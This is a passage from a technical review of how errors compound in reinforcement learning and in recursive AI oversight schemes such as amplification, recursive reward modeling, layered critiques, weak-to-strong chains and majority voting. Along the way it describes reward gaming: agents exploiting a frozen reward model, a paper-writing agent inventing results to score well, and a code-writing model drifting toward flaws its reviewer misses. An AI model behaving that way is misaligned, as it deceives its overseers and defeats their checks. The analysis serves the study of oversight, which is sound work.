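The rule helped greatly on Ant, a four-legged robot, but slightly hurt performance on HalfCheetah. In Atari games, where agents choose from a short list of actions, a more independent second estimate still helps. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explicitly train two value functions, although they share some layers. Their method beat double DQN on 47 of 57 games and overestimated values less.

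### Learning from data that nobody can add to

An agent that collects its own data has some protection against overestimates. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, sees the result and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this protection, because the agent has to learn from a fixed data set, such as records of human driving.

Suppose all ten actions are again worth 0, but the data cover only nine of them. The estimates are off by about 0.1 for those nine and by about 1 for the tenth. An agent that takes the highest estimate picks the tenth action 44% of the time, and its targets are 0.48 too high on average. Choosing only among the nine would reduce the average overestimate to 0.15. A test on held-out data would show an error of 0.1 in both cases, because the tenth action isn't in the data.

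*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting error extrapolation error and lists two causes besides missing data. If an action has random results, a small data set may show them in the wrong proportions. Even when the data include every relevant action, training may put most of its weight on situations that the current policy rarely reaches.

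They trained DDPG agents on three data sets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

- **Final buffer:** everything another agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random variation in its actions.
- **Concurrent:** the growing record of an agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from an expert.

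In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent case is the most surprising, since the two agents differed only in their initial networks and in which of them acted. The acting agent could test its mistaken estimates by acting on them. In the imitation case, the data contained no bad actions, so nothing in training lowered the offline agent's estimates for them, and it soon preferred them to the expert's actions.

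In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah. Its returns were negative while its value estimates were huge and positive, and more data of the same kind didn't close the gap. They explain this with the recursion from earlier in the report, except that ε now depends on the action. Training never directly reduces ε for actions outside the data, and each backup carries the errors for those actions to states where the data are plentiful.

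### How close to stay to the data

Both groups respond by limiting which actions can enter a target. BCQ, the method from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, trains a second model to generate actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and uses the critic to choose among them. It matched or beat the agent that collected the data on every task they tried, including one with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. They also prove that an agent which takes only recorded actions can be evaluated without extrapolation error in problems with a table of values and no randomness.

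Kumar and colleagues argue that requiring an agent to imitate the data this closely is too strict. If the data come from an agent that acted almost at random, an agent that has to resemble it will also act almost at random, even if the data contain enough information to do well. Their method, BEAR, instead lets the agent take any action that is reasonably likely in the data, without restricting how often it takes each one.

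In tests on data from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies, an unrestricted method often did well on the random data, where every action appears, and failed on the near-optimal data. BCQ did the reverse. BEAR learned from both, although its performance sometimes declined in long training runs. Random data are poor in every other respect, so the unrestricted method's success on them is good evidence that missing actions were the main problem. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods did worse than the policy that generated the data, and that a version of BCQ did better than any of them.

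A bound in Kumar and colleagues' paper describes the trade-off using the concentrability coefficient, C, which measures how much more often the allowed policies could visit a state than that state appears in the training data. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, a ratio of 100. If the average error on the data is 0.01 and all of it comes from that state, the error there is 10. The policy's average error is then 10% of 10, or 1, which is 100 times the average error on the data.

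The full coefficient combines such ratios for states one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with discounting. It is 1, the lowest possible value, if one policy produced the data and is also the only one allowed. It can be infinite if an allowed policy reaches a state that the data never contain. In the long run,

lost reward ≤ γCε/(1−γ)² + α/(1−γ)

Here ε is an average over the states in the data, but at each state it counts the errors on the actions that allowed policies might take. The second term measures the loss from the restriction, where α is the most that one restricted backup can lower the optimal values. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, allowing a wide range of policies, with C = 100 and α = 0, gives a bound of 90. Copying the data, with C = 1 and α = 0.5, gives 5.9. A moderate restriction, with C = 3 and α = 0.1, gives 3.7. Nobody can calculate C for a large problem, so designers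 try several degrees of restriction.

### Estimates that are low on purpose

Another way to discourage unfamiliar actions is to lower their scores. Two critics trained from different starting points tend to give similar scores where they have data and different scores elsewhere. Suppose both give a familiar action 10, while one gives an unfamiliar action 18 and the other gives it 4. Averaging the scores favors the unfamiliar action, 11 to 10, but taking the minimum favors the familiar one, 10 to 4. BCQ uses a weighted mixture of the lower and higher scores, so a designer can adjust how cautious the estimate is. With three quarters of the weight on the lower score, the unfamiliar action gets 7.5.

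If the unfamiliar action is really worth 11, the agent loses a point every time it has the choice, and an offline agent can't try the action to correct its estimate. Caution also fails when both critics make the same overestimate, because the minimum of the two is still too high.

The smaller-of-two rule nevertheless became the default in most advanced actor-critic algorithms, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), and researchers later developed a series of methods to correct its underestimation. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposes replacing the rule with a target based on an expectile loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other, and claims that this controls overestimation better than either double Q-learning or the smaller-of-two rule.

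### When extra data make the estimates worse

Including every relevant input isn't always enough. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, study a method that fits a linear model completely to its targets in each round. They show that its errors stay bounded if the next states used in the targets resemble the states in the data closely enough. The condition is that, for every estimate the model can produce, the ratio of its average square at the next states to its average square in the data doesn't exceed some fixed limit below 1/γ². At γ = 0.99, the first average can be only 2% larger than the second.

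This is because the error multiplier can be as large as γ times the square root of this ratio. In the two-state example the ratio was 4, which gives the multiplier of 1.98 found there. But if the features can represent the result of every possible backup, fitting doesn't enlarge errors, and ordinary coverage is enough. Being able to represent the true values doesn't guarantee this.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such amplification occurs in practice, under conditions that favored the learner. They trained an agent on each of six standard tasks and used its final policy as the target policy to evaluate, with the last hidden layer of the agent's own value network as features. Every data set contained a million samples from the target policy, to which the researchers added samples from a random policy. They also chose the strength of the penalty on large weights using the true error, which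 an offline learner couldn't do. The table gives the root mean square value error for a method that solves for TD's final estimate directly.

| Random samples added | Hopper (average value 321) | Walker2d (average value 337) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Adding correct data changed how much weight each state got in the fit, and the error on Hopper rose almost eightfold. In ordinary supervised learning, one would expect such data to be harmless or useful. An error of 17 on a value of 321 may be tolerable, but samples from weaker trained policies sometimes caused much larger errors. In 9 of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, the error exceeded 1,000. In 19 of the 24, it was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so one couldn't reliably tell from the estimates which policy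 was better.

The models were linear with fixed features, so the figures don't carry over directly to a network that keeps adjusting its features. Reweighting the samples could also have helped in these experiments because about a third or more of every data set came from the target policy. Real offline data may contain no such samples.

### Training on the subquestions too

Iterated amplification also has a coverage problem, because model X's answers to subquestions become part of its training targets. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to cover every subquestion that comes up. The mix of questions also determines how the model divides its limited capacity among them.

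Their permutation task shows how much the mix of questions can matter. A permutation rearranges 64 items, and the system must work out where an item ends up after k rearrangements, for k from 2 to 63. To answer for k = 40, the system asks X about k = 20 twice. X learned those answers from questions about k = 10, and so on down. Picking k evenly from the whole range would have made 52% of the questions about values of 32 or more, and only 3% about 2 and 3, on which all the others depend. The designers instead picked evenly among five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63), so each got about a fifth of the questions.

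They could do this because a short program split the questions, so they knew in advance which subquestions would occur. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if people did the splitting, the designer would start from the questions of interest and have to build a suitable mix of questions. One practical approach is to record the subquestions people ask, add them to the training set, and repeat this as X and the people's habits change.

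It is easy to underestimate how much gaps in X's training set raise the error rate of verdicts. Suppose X is wrong on 1% of the kinds of questions in its training set and on 30% of other kinds. If one subquestion in ten is of another kind, X gives a wrong subanswer 3.9% of the time. A verdict that needs three correct subanswers is then wrong 11% of the time instead of 3%. X still scores 99% on any test drawn from its training questions.

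### How a flawed judge's student becomes the next judge

Leike and colleagues explain that a reward model must accurately score states the agent has never visited, so that the agent can find good behavior and avoid harmful behavior. They know of no principled solution. As partial remedies, they suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training data to include all the relevant cases. They consider the problem more serious for the reward model than for the agent's policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound.

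In a 2018 Atari experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model, so that no further feedback could correct it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. The reward model had been adequate for the earlier agent's behavior, but the new agent found behavior that the model overrated.

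Maximization bias alone would not make true quality collapse. If true quality and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with the same variance, picking the highest-scoring of many outputs still improves true quality, by half as much as it raises the score. True quality falls only if large errors are concentrated in unusual, poor behavior, which ordinary test cases rarely include.

Recursive reward modeling adds another step, because the agent trained on a reward model's scores goes on to help judge its successor. The following hypothetical case traces one mistake through two rounds:

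1. The user trains A₁ to review programs for security flaws and judges its reviews. In one uncommon coding style, the user can't see the flaws and rewards reviews that call the code safe. The reward model learns this preference, and A₁ learns to give such reviews.
2. A₁ misses half the flawed programs in that style and about 1% of the others. The style makes up 2% of an ordinary test set of flawed programs, so A₁ misses 2% overall, which looks acceptable.
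3. The user trains A₂ to write programs and relies on A₁'s reviews to judge them. A second reward model learns from these judgments that code in the style is usually safe.
4. A₂ maximizes the second reward model's score and drifts toward the style, which now accounts for 80% of its flawed programs. A₁ therefore misses 40% of them.

A₁ doesn't change between the second step and the fourth. Its error rate rises twentyfold because A₂'s training has made the style 40 times as common, the kind of ratio that the concentrability coefficient measures. Retesting A₁ on the original test set would still give an error rate of 2%. To fix this, the user would have to check reviews of A₂'s latest programs without A₁'s help, and use the corrections to retrain both A₁ and the second reward model. If A₂ becomes a reviewer in round three before this happens, it may never have learned to recognize flaws in the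 style that its own training made common.

### A gap that true outcomes did not close

The mistake in the last example began with a wrong human judgment, but training data can have gaps even when every label is correct. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, trains its value estimates on the final results of games against itself. Those results contain no errors of judgment, but self-play can still leave out positions that neither side has a reason to create.

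In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though they lost to human amateurs. They won by leading KataGo into blunders, and human experts could learn to do the same. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They added hand-made positions to the training data, trained the program repeatedly against new adversaries, and changed the type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of the defended programs, mostly by exploiting variations of the same basic weakness.

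## Dividing a hard evaluation into assisted levels

Most remedies for gaps in coverage end with a person checking the unfamiliar cases. When the work is too long or too technical for a person to check alone, recursive reward modeling and amplification divide the evaluation into parts and give some of them to assistants. Each added level can introduce mistakes, though it sometimes also gives someone a chance to catch them.

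### What a division has to satisfy

Leike and colleagues set three conditions for dividing an evaluation among assistants. Each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the work under review, the tasks together must cover everything that matters, and the user must be able to combine the results into one evaluation. In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant checks whether the agent performed the experiments correctly, whether the results are new and interesting, and whether the paper reports them clearly and accurately.

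Assisting is often simpler because the assistant only has to respond to one finished piece of work. Leike and colleagues compare this with statements in logic that alternate between "there is" and "for every". An example is the claim that there is a program that survives every attack. A₂ proposes a program, A₁ looks for an attack on that program, and the user only checks whether the attack works. Each level of recursion allows one more alternation. The scheme relies on A₁ being thorough, since the user will approve an insecure program if A₁ misses the one attack that works.

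If the assistant's task is as hard as the original, the recursion makes no progress. For example, if the only way to check a result is to repeat the experiment, the assistant needs the same skills as the researcher agent, and the user can't judge the repeat any better than the original. Adding another assistant to judge the repeat leads to the same problem. An assistant that only reads the paper has a simpler task, but it can't tell whether the data are real.

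If the division omits a check on the data, an agent rewarded for clear, novel papers can score well by inventing results, which takes less work than running experiments. To find such omissions, Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal leaves out. Real-world outcomes could also provide feedback on the division. But the second agent can only point out omissions it has learned to recognize, and the outcomes may come late.

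Complete and accurate reports can still mislead a person who doesn't see what they imply together. Suppose one assistant reports that a program records everything users type so that they can undo mistakes, and another reports that the program sends its records to the developer after a crash. Both features are common, but together they send users' passwords to the developer. A person who considers the reports one at a time may approve both features. If the assistants leave out details that look harmless on their own, even a careful person can't make the connection.

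### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on problems that a short program could divide, so the division met all three conditions by design. The table shows how the program split each question and how often the training process called it.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Apply half of the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
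| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step of the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
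| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Set the first open position to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Supervised learning from true answers needed tens of millions of examples for these tasks. Amplification needed only thousands of calls, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed fewer calls because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it, and more computation because the system had to produce its own targets.

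Accuracy on the permutation task fell slightly with each level of depth because the amplified system needs two correct answers from the previous level. If the model X gets 99% of those right and its mistakes are independent, the amplified system gets about 98% right. X then adds errors of its own when it imitates the amplified system's answers. By the earlier branching calculation, an imitation error of 0.1% at each level would grow to about 3% at the fifth and deepest level. X still learned the tasks because its errors on the simplest questions quickly fell to almost zero, so few errors carried over to the harder ones.

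The division for the network task also included checks. When X gave the first step of a route, the program compared it with an alternative, either a second answer from X or a random neighbor, and discarded any point that wasn't connected to the start. If both were connected, it got distances from X and kept the closer one. If the answers were inconsistent, the program could return a question mark instead of a number. These checks could therefore remove a wrong subanswer at the next level before it caused more errors.

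During training, the problems grew from 8 elements to 64, increasing in size whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The amplified system produced those answers, so the threshold measured X's agreement with that system, not its accuracy. The researchers could also compare X with the true answers, but on a task without known answers they could have measured only agreement. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

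### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI group that included Leike and Christiano applied the idea to whole novels. A program cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words) each. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, summarizes each passage. It then summarizes those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which leaves about 20. It summarizes these in groups of up to eight, then turns the few that remain into a summary of the book. At each level the model also sees earlier summaries from the same level, so it can follow the story.

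The summarizer learned first from summaries that people wrote, and then by reward modeling from people's comparisons of pairs of the model's own summaries. Above the lowest level, the labelers read the model's summaries instead of the book, so the model was helping them judge its own later work. This saved time, because reading a whole book took a labeler over 12 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the divided tasks.

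For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

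Full-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Their labelers had judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. If a passage summary says that a character died when she only fainted, a higher summary that repeats the mistake can still get the highest score. In the earlier recursion's terms, the scores on single tasks measure the new error at each level, ε, while the full-book score measures the total.

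Omissions accumulate in the same way. Suppose an important detail has an 80% chance of surviving each summary. With four levels of summaries, it reaches the top only 41% of the time, even though each summary looks fairly complete. When Wu and colleagues gave their summaries to a separate question-answering model, it did better with the roughly page-length set of summaries one level below the top than with the final summary, as expected when every level shortens the text.

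Some mistakes came from the division itself. The model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and it reported a proposal of marriage. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something that happens 200 pages later. Slowly growing resentment may be a main theme but appear only in dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary misses it. More training on the same tree would not recover information that lower levels had discarded.

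Training on the upper levels brought little benefit. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One difficulty was that each round of training changed the model's summaries, and so changed the inputs to the levels above. They call this auto-induced distributional shift, and expected it to be worst near the top of the tree. They did not measure it systematically, but found that more training at the lowest level usually improved ratings one level up. Labelers also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor summaries at one level made the training signal at the next level less reliable.

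Wu and colleagues describe an alternative they did not use, in which the task at every level would have been to summarize the original text, with the lower summaries serving only as help. A labeler who found a contradiction could then have consulted the book. This would have anchored every level to the original text for a moderate amount of extra reading, since one passage took about two and a half minutes to read and the passages below a second-level summary took about half an hour. They decided against it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

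### Critiques of critiques

A person evaluating an answer can get criticism of it instead of summaries of its parts. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tests whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this remains true at higher levels. Thirty-two people with bachelor's degrees answered multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions per task. At the first level, a person read two answers with their reasoning, criticized them and gave their own answer. At the second level, a person also read two of these critiques, and at the third, two second-level critiques.

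In a separate experiment with harder questions, Qwen language models wrote the answers and all the critiques below the person's level. The table gives the accuracy of people's answers in percent, with their accuracy without help in the first column.

| Material to evaluate | Alone | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's work, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People's work, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
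| 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| 72-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| 72-billion-parameter model, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people evaluated other people's work, accuracy rose at every level, including on three more tasks that stopped at level 2. Extra effort explains part of the improvement. On mathematics, a majority vote among seven separate answers took about as much work as one third-level critique and reached 85.9% accuracy. The gains at level 3 are also small. The 6.3-point gain on the English test is four questions out of 64, and the 3.1-point gain in mathematics is two.

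With AI-written material, accuracy was lower at level 3 than at level 2 in three of the four cases. Averaged over the four, it was 39.1% for people working alone, 62.1% at level 1, 64.5% at level 2 and 64.1% at level 3. Most of the first increase came from seeing the models' answers, which were right 56.8% of the time. At levels 1 and 2, people's answers were about five points more accurate than the AI material from one level below, but at level 3 the gap was only about two points. Wen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty relationship can hold recursively. Their results support this for the first two levels, but only weakly for the third.

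A short calculation shows why gains are likely to shrink with depth. Suppose each of the two inputs is right with probability a, independently of the other, and the evaluator accepts any answer on which they agree. When only one is right, the evaluator picks it with probability c. Its accuracy is then

a² + 2a(1−a)c

If c is one half, this equals a, so the extra level adds nothing. If c is higher, the gain is 2a(1−a)(c − ½), which shrinks as a approaches 1 because the inputs disagree less often. To go from 66.3% to 82.5% in mathematics this way, people would need a c of about 86%. With the same c, the next two levels would reach 93% and 98%, but they actually reached 90.6% and 93.8%, possibly because two critiques of the same pair of answers often share a mistake.

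When AI models also did the final evaluation, c was much lower. Wen and colleagues measured it on questions that the models often got wrong. With one right and one wrong answer to compare, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 9B did so 42.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the Qwen model corrected them only 1.1% of the time. In most tests with only AI models, critiques at any level improved little or not at all on the first answers. These models were small, so the numbers may not apply to stronger ones, but evaluators could use the same calculation to decide whether another level is worth adding.

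### Chains of increasingly strong students

Critiques add levels without changing the evaluators, but each round of a recursive scheme also trains a new model on the judgments of a weaker one. Burns and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker ones. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that in the chess-puzzle experiments from the 2023 paper, going through models of intermediate size could work better than going directly from a weak teacher to a strong student.

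The 2026 paper did not find this benefit with a different training method, on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's own outputs. Only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned by reinforcement learning. Each larger model in a chain then learned from the one before it. At 3 billion parameters, the chained student scored 60.4%, compared with 61.4% for a student that learned directly from the smallest model. At 7 billion, chained students scored 70.0% to 71.3%, compared with 72.7% for the direct student, and at 14 billion the scores were 76.8% and 77.7%, respectively.

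Longer chains ended 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than shorter ones, so errors did not grow dramatically over as many as four transfers, but the intermediate teachers brought no gain. Training the student directly with reinforcement learning beat every version with a weak teacher. The rising scores along a chain could be misleading, since larger students are more capable to begin with. Measuring the chain's effect requires a comparison with direct transfer to a student of the same size.

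Leaving out doubtful labels seems to help. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a chain of language models on strategy games, from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters to a student with 14 billion. A learned filter predicts which of the weaker teacher's labels can be trusted, and the student trains only on those. Over three iterations, the ordinary chain scored 30.1, 34.2 and 39.1, and the filtered chain scored 36.9, 40.1 and 48.2. The paper describes an advantage that widens with each iteration, but the gaps are 6.8, 5.9 and 9.1 points. The researchers chose this domain because a large chess data set gave them enough examples to train the filter. In a domain with fewer reliable examples, the filter would be another evaluator with its own errors.

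*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its framework, that a strong model trained on weak labels does not generally converge to the right answers, so adding more weak labels is not enough by itself. Both the labels and the model's earlier knowledge are biased, and combining them usually leaves some bias. The proof covers a single transfer, but in a chain of transfers the next model would inherit the remaining bias.

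### When every step has to succeed

Smaller steps make each evaluation easier, but more steps are needed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a process in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They calculate how many steps give the best chance of success. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

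The calculation uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. Equal players each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues distinguish general ability from skill at a particular oversight task. Let G be the total gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, which n steps divide equally. Let A be the advantage in task skill that an overseer has over a system of the same general ability. In the simplest version, where an extra point of general ability adds one point of task skill on both sides, the chance that all n steps succeed is

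[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

These are the results for three cases.

| Steps | G = 400, A = 0 | G = 400, A = 400 | G = 1,600, A = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| 16 | below 0.1% | 17.4% | 75.4% |

With no advantage, the overseer is more likely to fail than to succeed at a step of any size. More steps only add opportunities to fail, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. With an advantage, the overseer is more likely to succeed than to fail at a small enough step, so using more steps can help. Two steps are best in the middle column. In the last column, a single step almost always fails, but eight steps raise the overall chance of success to 78%. Beyond that, the success rate of each step barely rises as it approaches its limit of 99%, so adding many more steps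 lowers the overall chance, to about 65% at 32 steps.

To apply the model, Engels and colleagues estimated how task skill changes with general ability in real language models. One task was debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and another model judges. For a gap of 400 points, the best number of steps gave a success rate of 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. This result is also an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and their strongest model was only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

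In this model, no later step can repair a failed one, which corresponds to L = 1 in the earlier recursion. The total failure probability therefore rises by about ε per step while it is small. A division with checks, like the one for the network task, could lower this probability.

Engels and colleagues also warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could either compound errors or weaken them. If the five steps with a 90% success rate always failed on the same occasions, the overall success rate would be 90% instead of 59%. If flaws that slipped through one step made the next one harder, so that the success rate fell from 90% to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, the overall rate would be 32%. Wu and colleagues' labelers agreed less when their input summaries were less coherent, which suggests that the second kind of dependence does occur.

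## Using repeated judgments and debate to correct errors

In Engels and colleagues' model, one failed step ruins the whole chain because no later step can repair it. Engineers often make up for unreliable parts by using several copies of each. For example, a computer can run a calculation three times and take the majority result. A recursive scheme can likewise put the same question to several copies of a model. This removes many random mistakes, but it doesn't help when an argument is too long for any copy to check. Debate, in which one model is rewarded for exposing another's mistakes, is meant for such arguments.

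### Trading capability for reliability

Christiano described the problem in 2016, two years before the amplification experiments. Capability amplification, his name for combining many decisions by weak agents into a stronger system, raises the failure rate. After several rounds, the rate can approach 100% even if it starts tiny. His remedy, reliability amplification, combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a system that behaves well more often.

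In his scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. The chance that two or more copies are bad is only about 3ε², but the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the two good copies can't recognize a good proposal, the bad copy's proposal wins a third of the time and the error rate stays at ε. If the bad copy's proposal wins only one time in ten, the error rate falls to 0.3ε.

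Voting has a cost, because copies that spend time criticizing one another's proposals have less time to think about their own. Suppose a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of voting lowers capability by Δ and divides the error rate by R. It takes log R′/log R rounds of voting to undo the extra errors from one round of capability amplification. The combination therefore makes progress only if

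Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

If capability amplification multiplies errors by 10 and voting divides them by 3, each round of amplification needs about 2.1 rounds of voting to offset its errors. Amplification must therefore gain more than 2.1 times the capability lost in a round of voting. If voting can reduce ε to something like ε², this condition always holds once ε is small enough, because voting divides errors by a larger factor as ε shrinks. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain. He warned that if reliability amplification works poorly, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak aligned ones.

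Agents that learn from rewards get some of this protection without voting. If a judge errs at random 1% of the time and its scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score of any action changes by at most 0.01. The agent will still avoid actions that are much worse than the alternatives. Averaging doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular action.

### The threshold for a majority vote

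By the earlier branching calculation, an answer that needs b correct subanswers is wrong with a probability of about bε, where ε is the error rate of each subanswer. If three independent attempts go to a majority vote, the result is wrong when at least two of them are, which has a probability of about 3(bε)². Voting removes more error than combining adds if 3b²ε² is less than ε, so the threshold is

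ε < 1/(3b²)

For b = 10, that is about 0.33%. The table gives exact error rates for a scheme that repeats this at several levels, using each level's voted answers as the next level's subanswers.

| Error per subanswer at the start | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.3% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 0.89% | 2.1% |
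| 1% | 2.6% | 13% | 86% | about 100% |

Voting makes the multiplier L depend on the error itself, since 3b²ε² is ε times 3b²ε. For b = 10, L is about 0.3 when the error is 0.1% and about 3 when it is 1%. Errors below the threshold where L = 1 therefore shrink by a larger factor at each level, and errors above it grow by a larger factor. Near the threshold, an auditor can learn very little from one level, because errors of 0.3% and 0.4% both barely change.

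It also matters where the vote takes place. Three attempts with ten subanswers each require 30 calls to the model. With a 1% error rate per subanswer, a vote on the three finished answers leaves an error rate of 2.6%. The same 30 calls could instead produce three versions of each subanswer. Voting on each subanswer lowers its error rate to 0.03%, and combining the ten results gives an error rate of 0.3%. However, voting on subanswers doesn't catch mistakes in the combining step.

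In iterated amplification, a single model is then trained to reproduce the voted answers, which adds new errors. If training adds an error of δ at each level, the total error e satisfies e = 3b²e² + δ once it stops changing. This equation has a solution only if δ is at most 1/(12b²), or about 0.08% for b = 10. Above that limit, the error grows at every level, however accurate the simplest answers were.

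### Mistakes that the copies share

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of questions, and every copy makes the same half of those mistakes. Voting nearly eliminates the other half, but the error rate can't fall below 0.5%. If all the mistakes were independent, it would fall to 0.03%.

Shared mistakes also undo the benefit of a low error rate in a deep scheme. If a fraction s of each subanswer's errors is common to all copies, and all three attempts use the same b subquestions, all three are wrong together with a probability of about bsε. The multiplier L is then at least bs, however small ε is. With ten subquestions and half of the mistakes in common, L is at least 5, and it can fall below 1 only if the copies share less than a tenth of their mistakes. Splitting the question differently in each attempt could help, since a mistake on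 one subquestion would then affect fewer attempts.

Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes they learned in training. One possible solution is to use models from different companies, just as double Q-learning uses a second set of estimates to score a choice. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much such models differ.

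Their measure, CAPA, is how much two models agree beyond chance, divided by the most they could. Take two models that are each right on 90% of a yes-or-no test. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer 82% of the time. If they instead agree 91% of the time, their CAPA score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. A majority vote among three models this similar would be wrong at least 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent models. On tests with more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for each model's confidence.

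Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, the newest from early 2025, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance agreement. This trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests). Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they don't explain much of the trend.

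In a second experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

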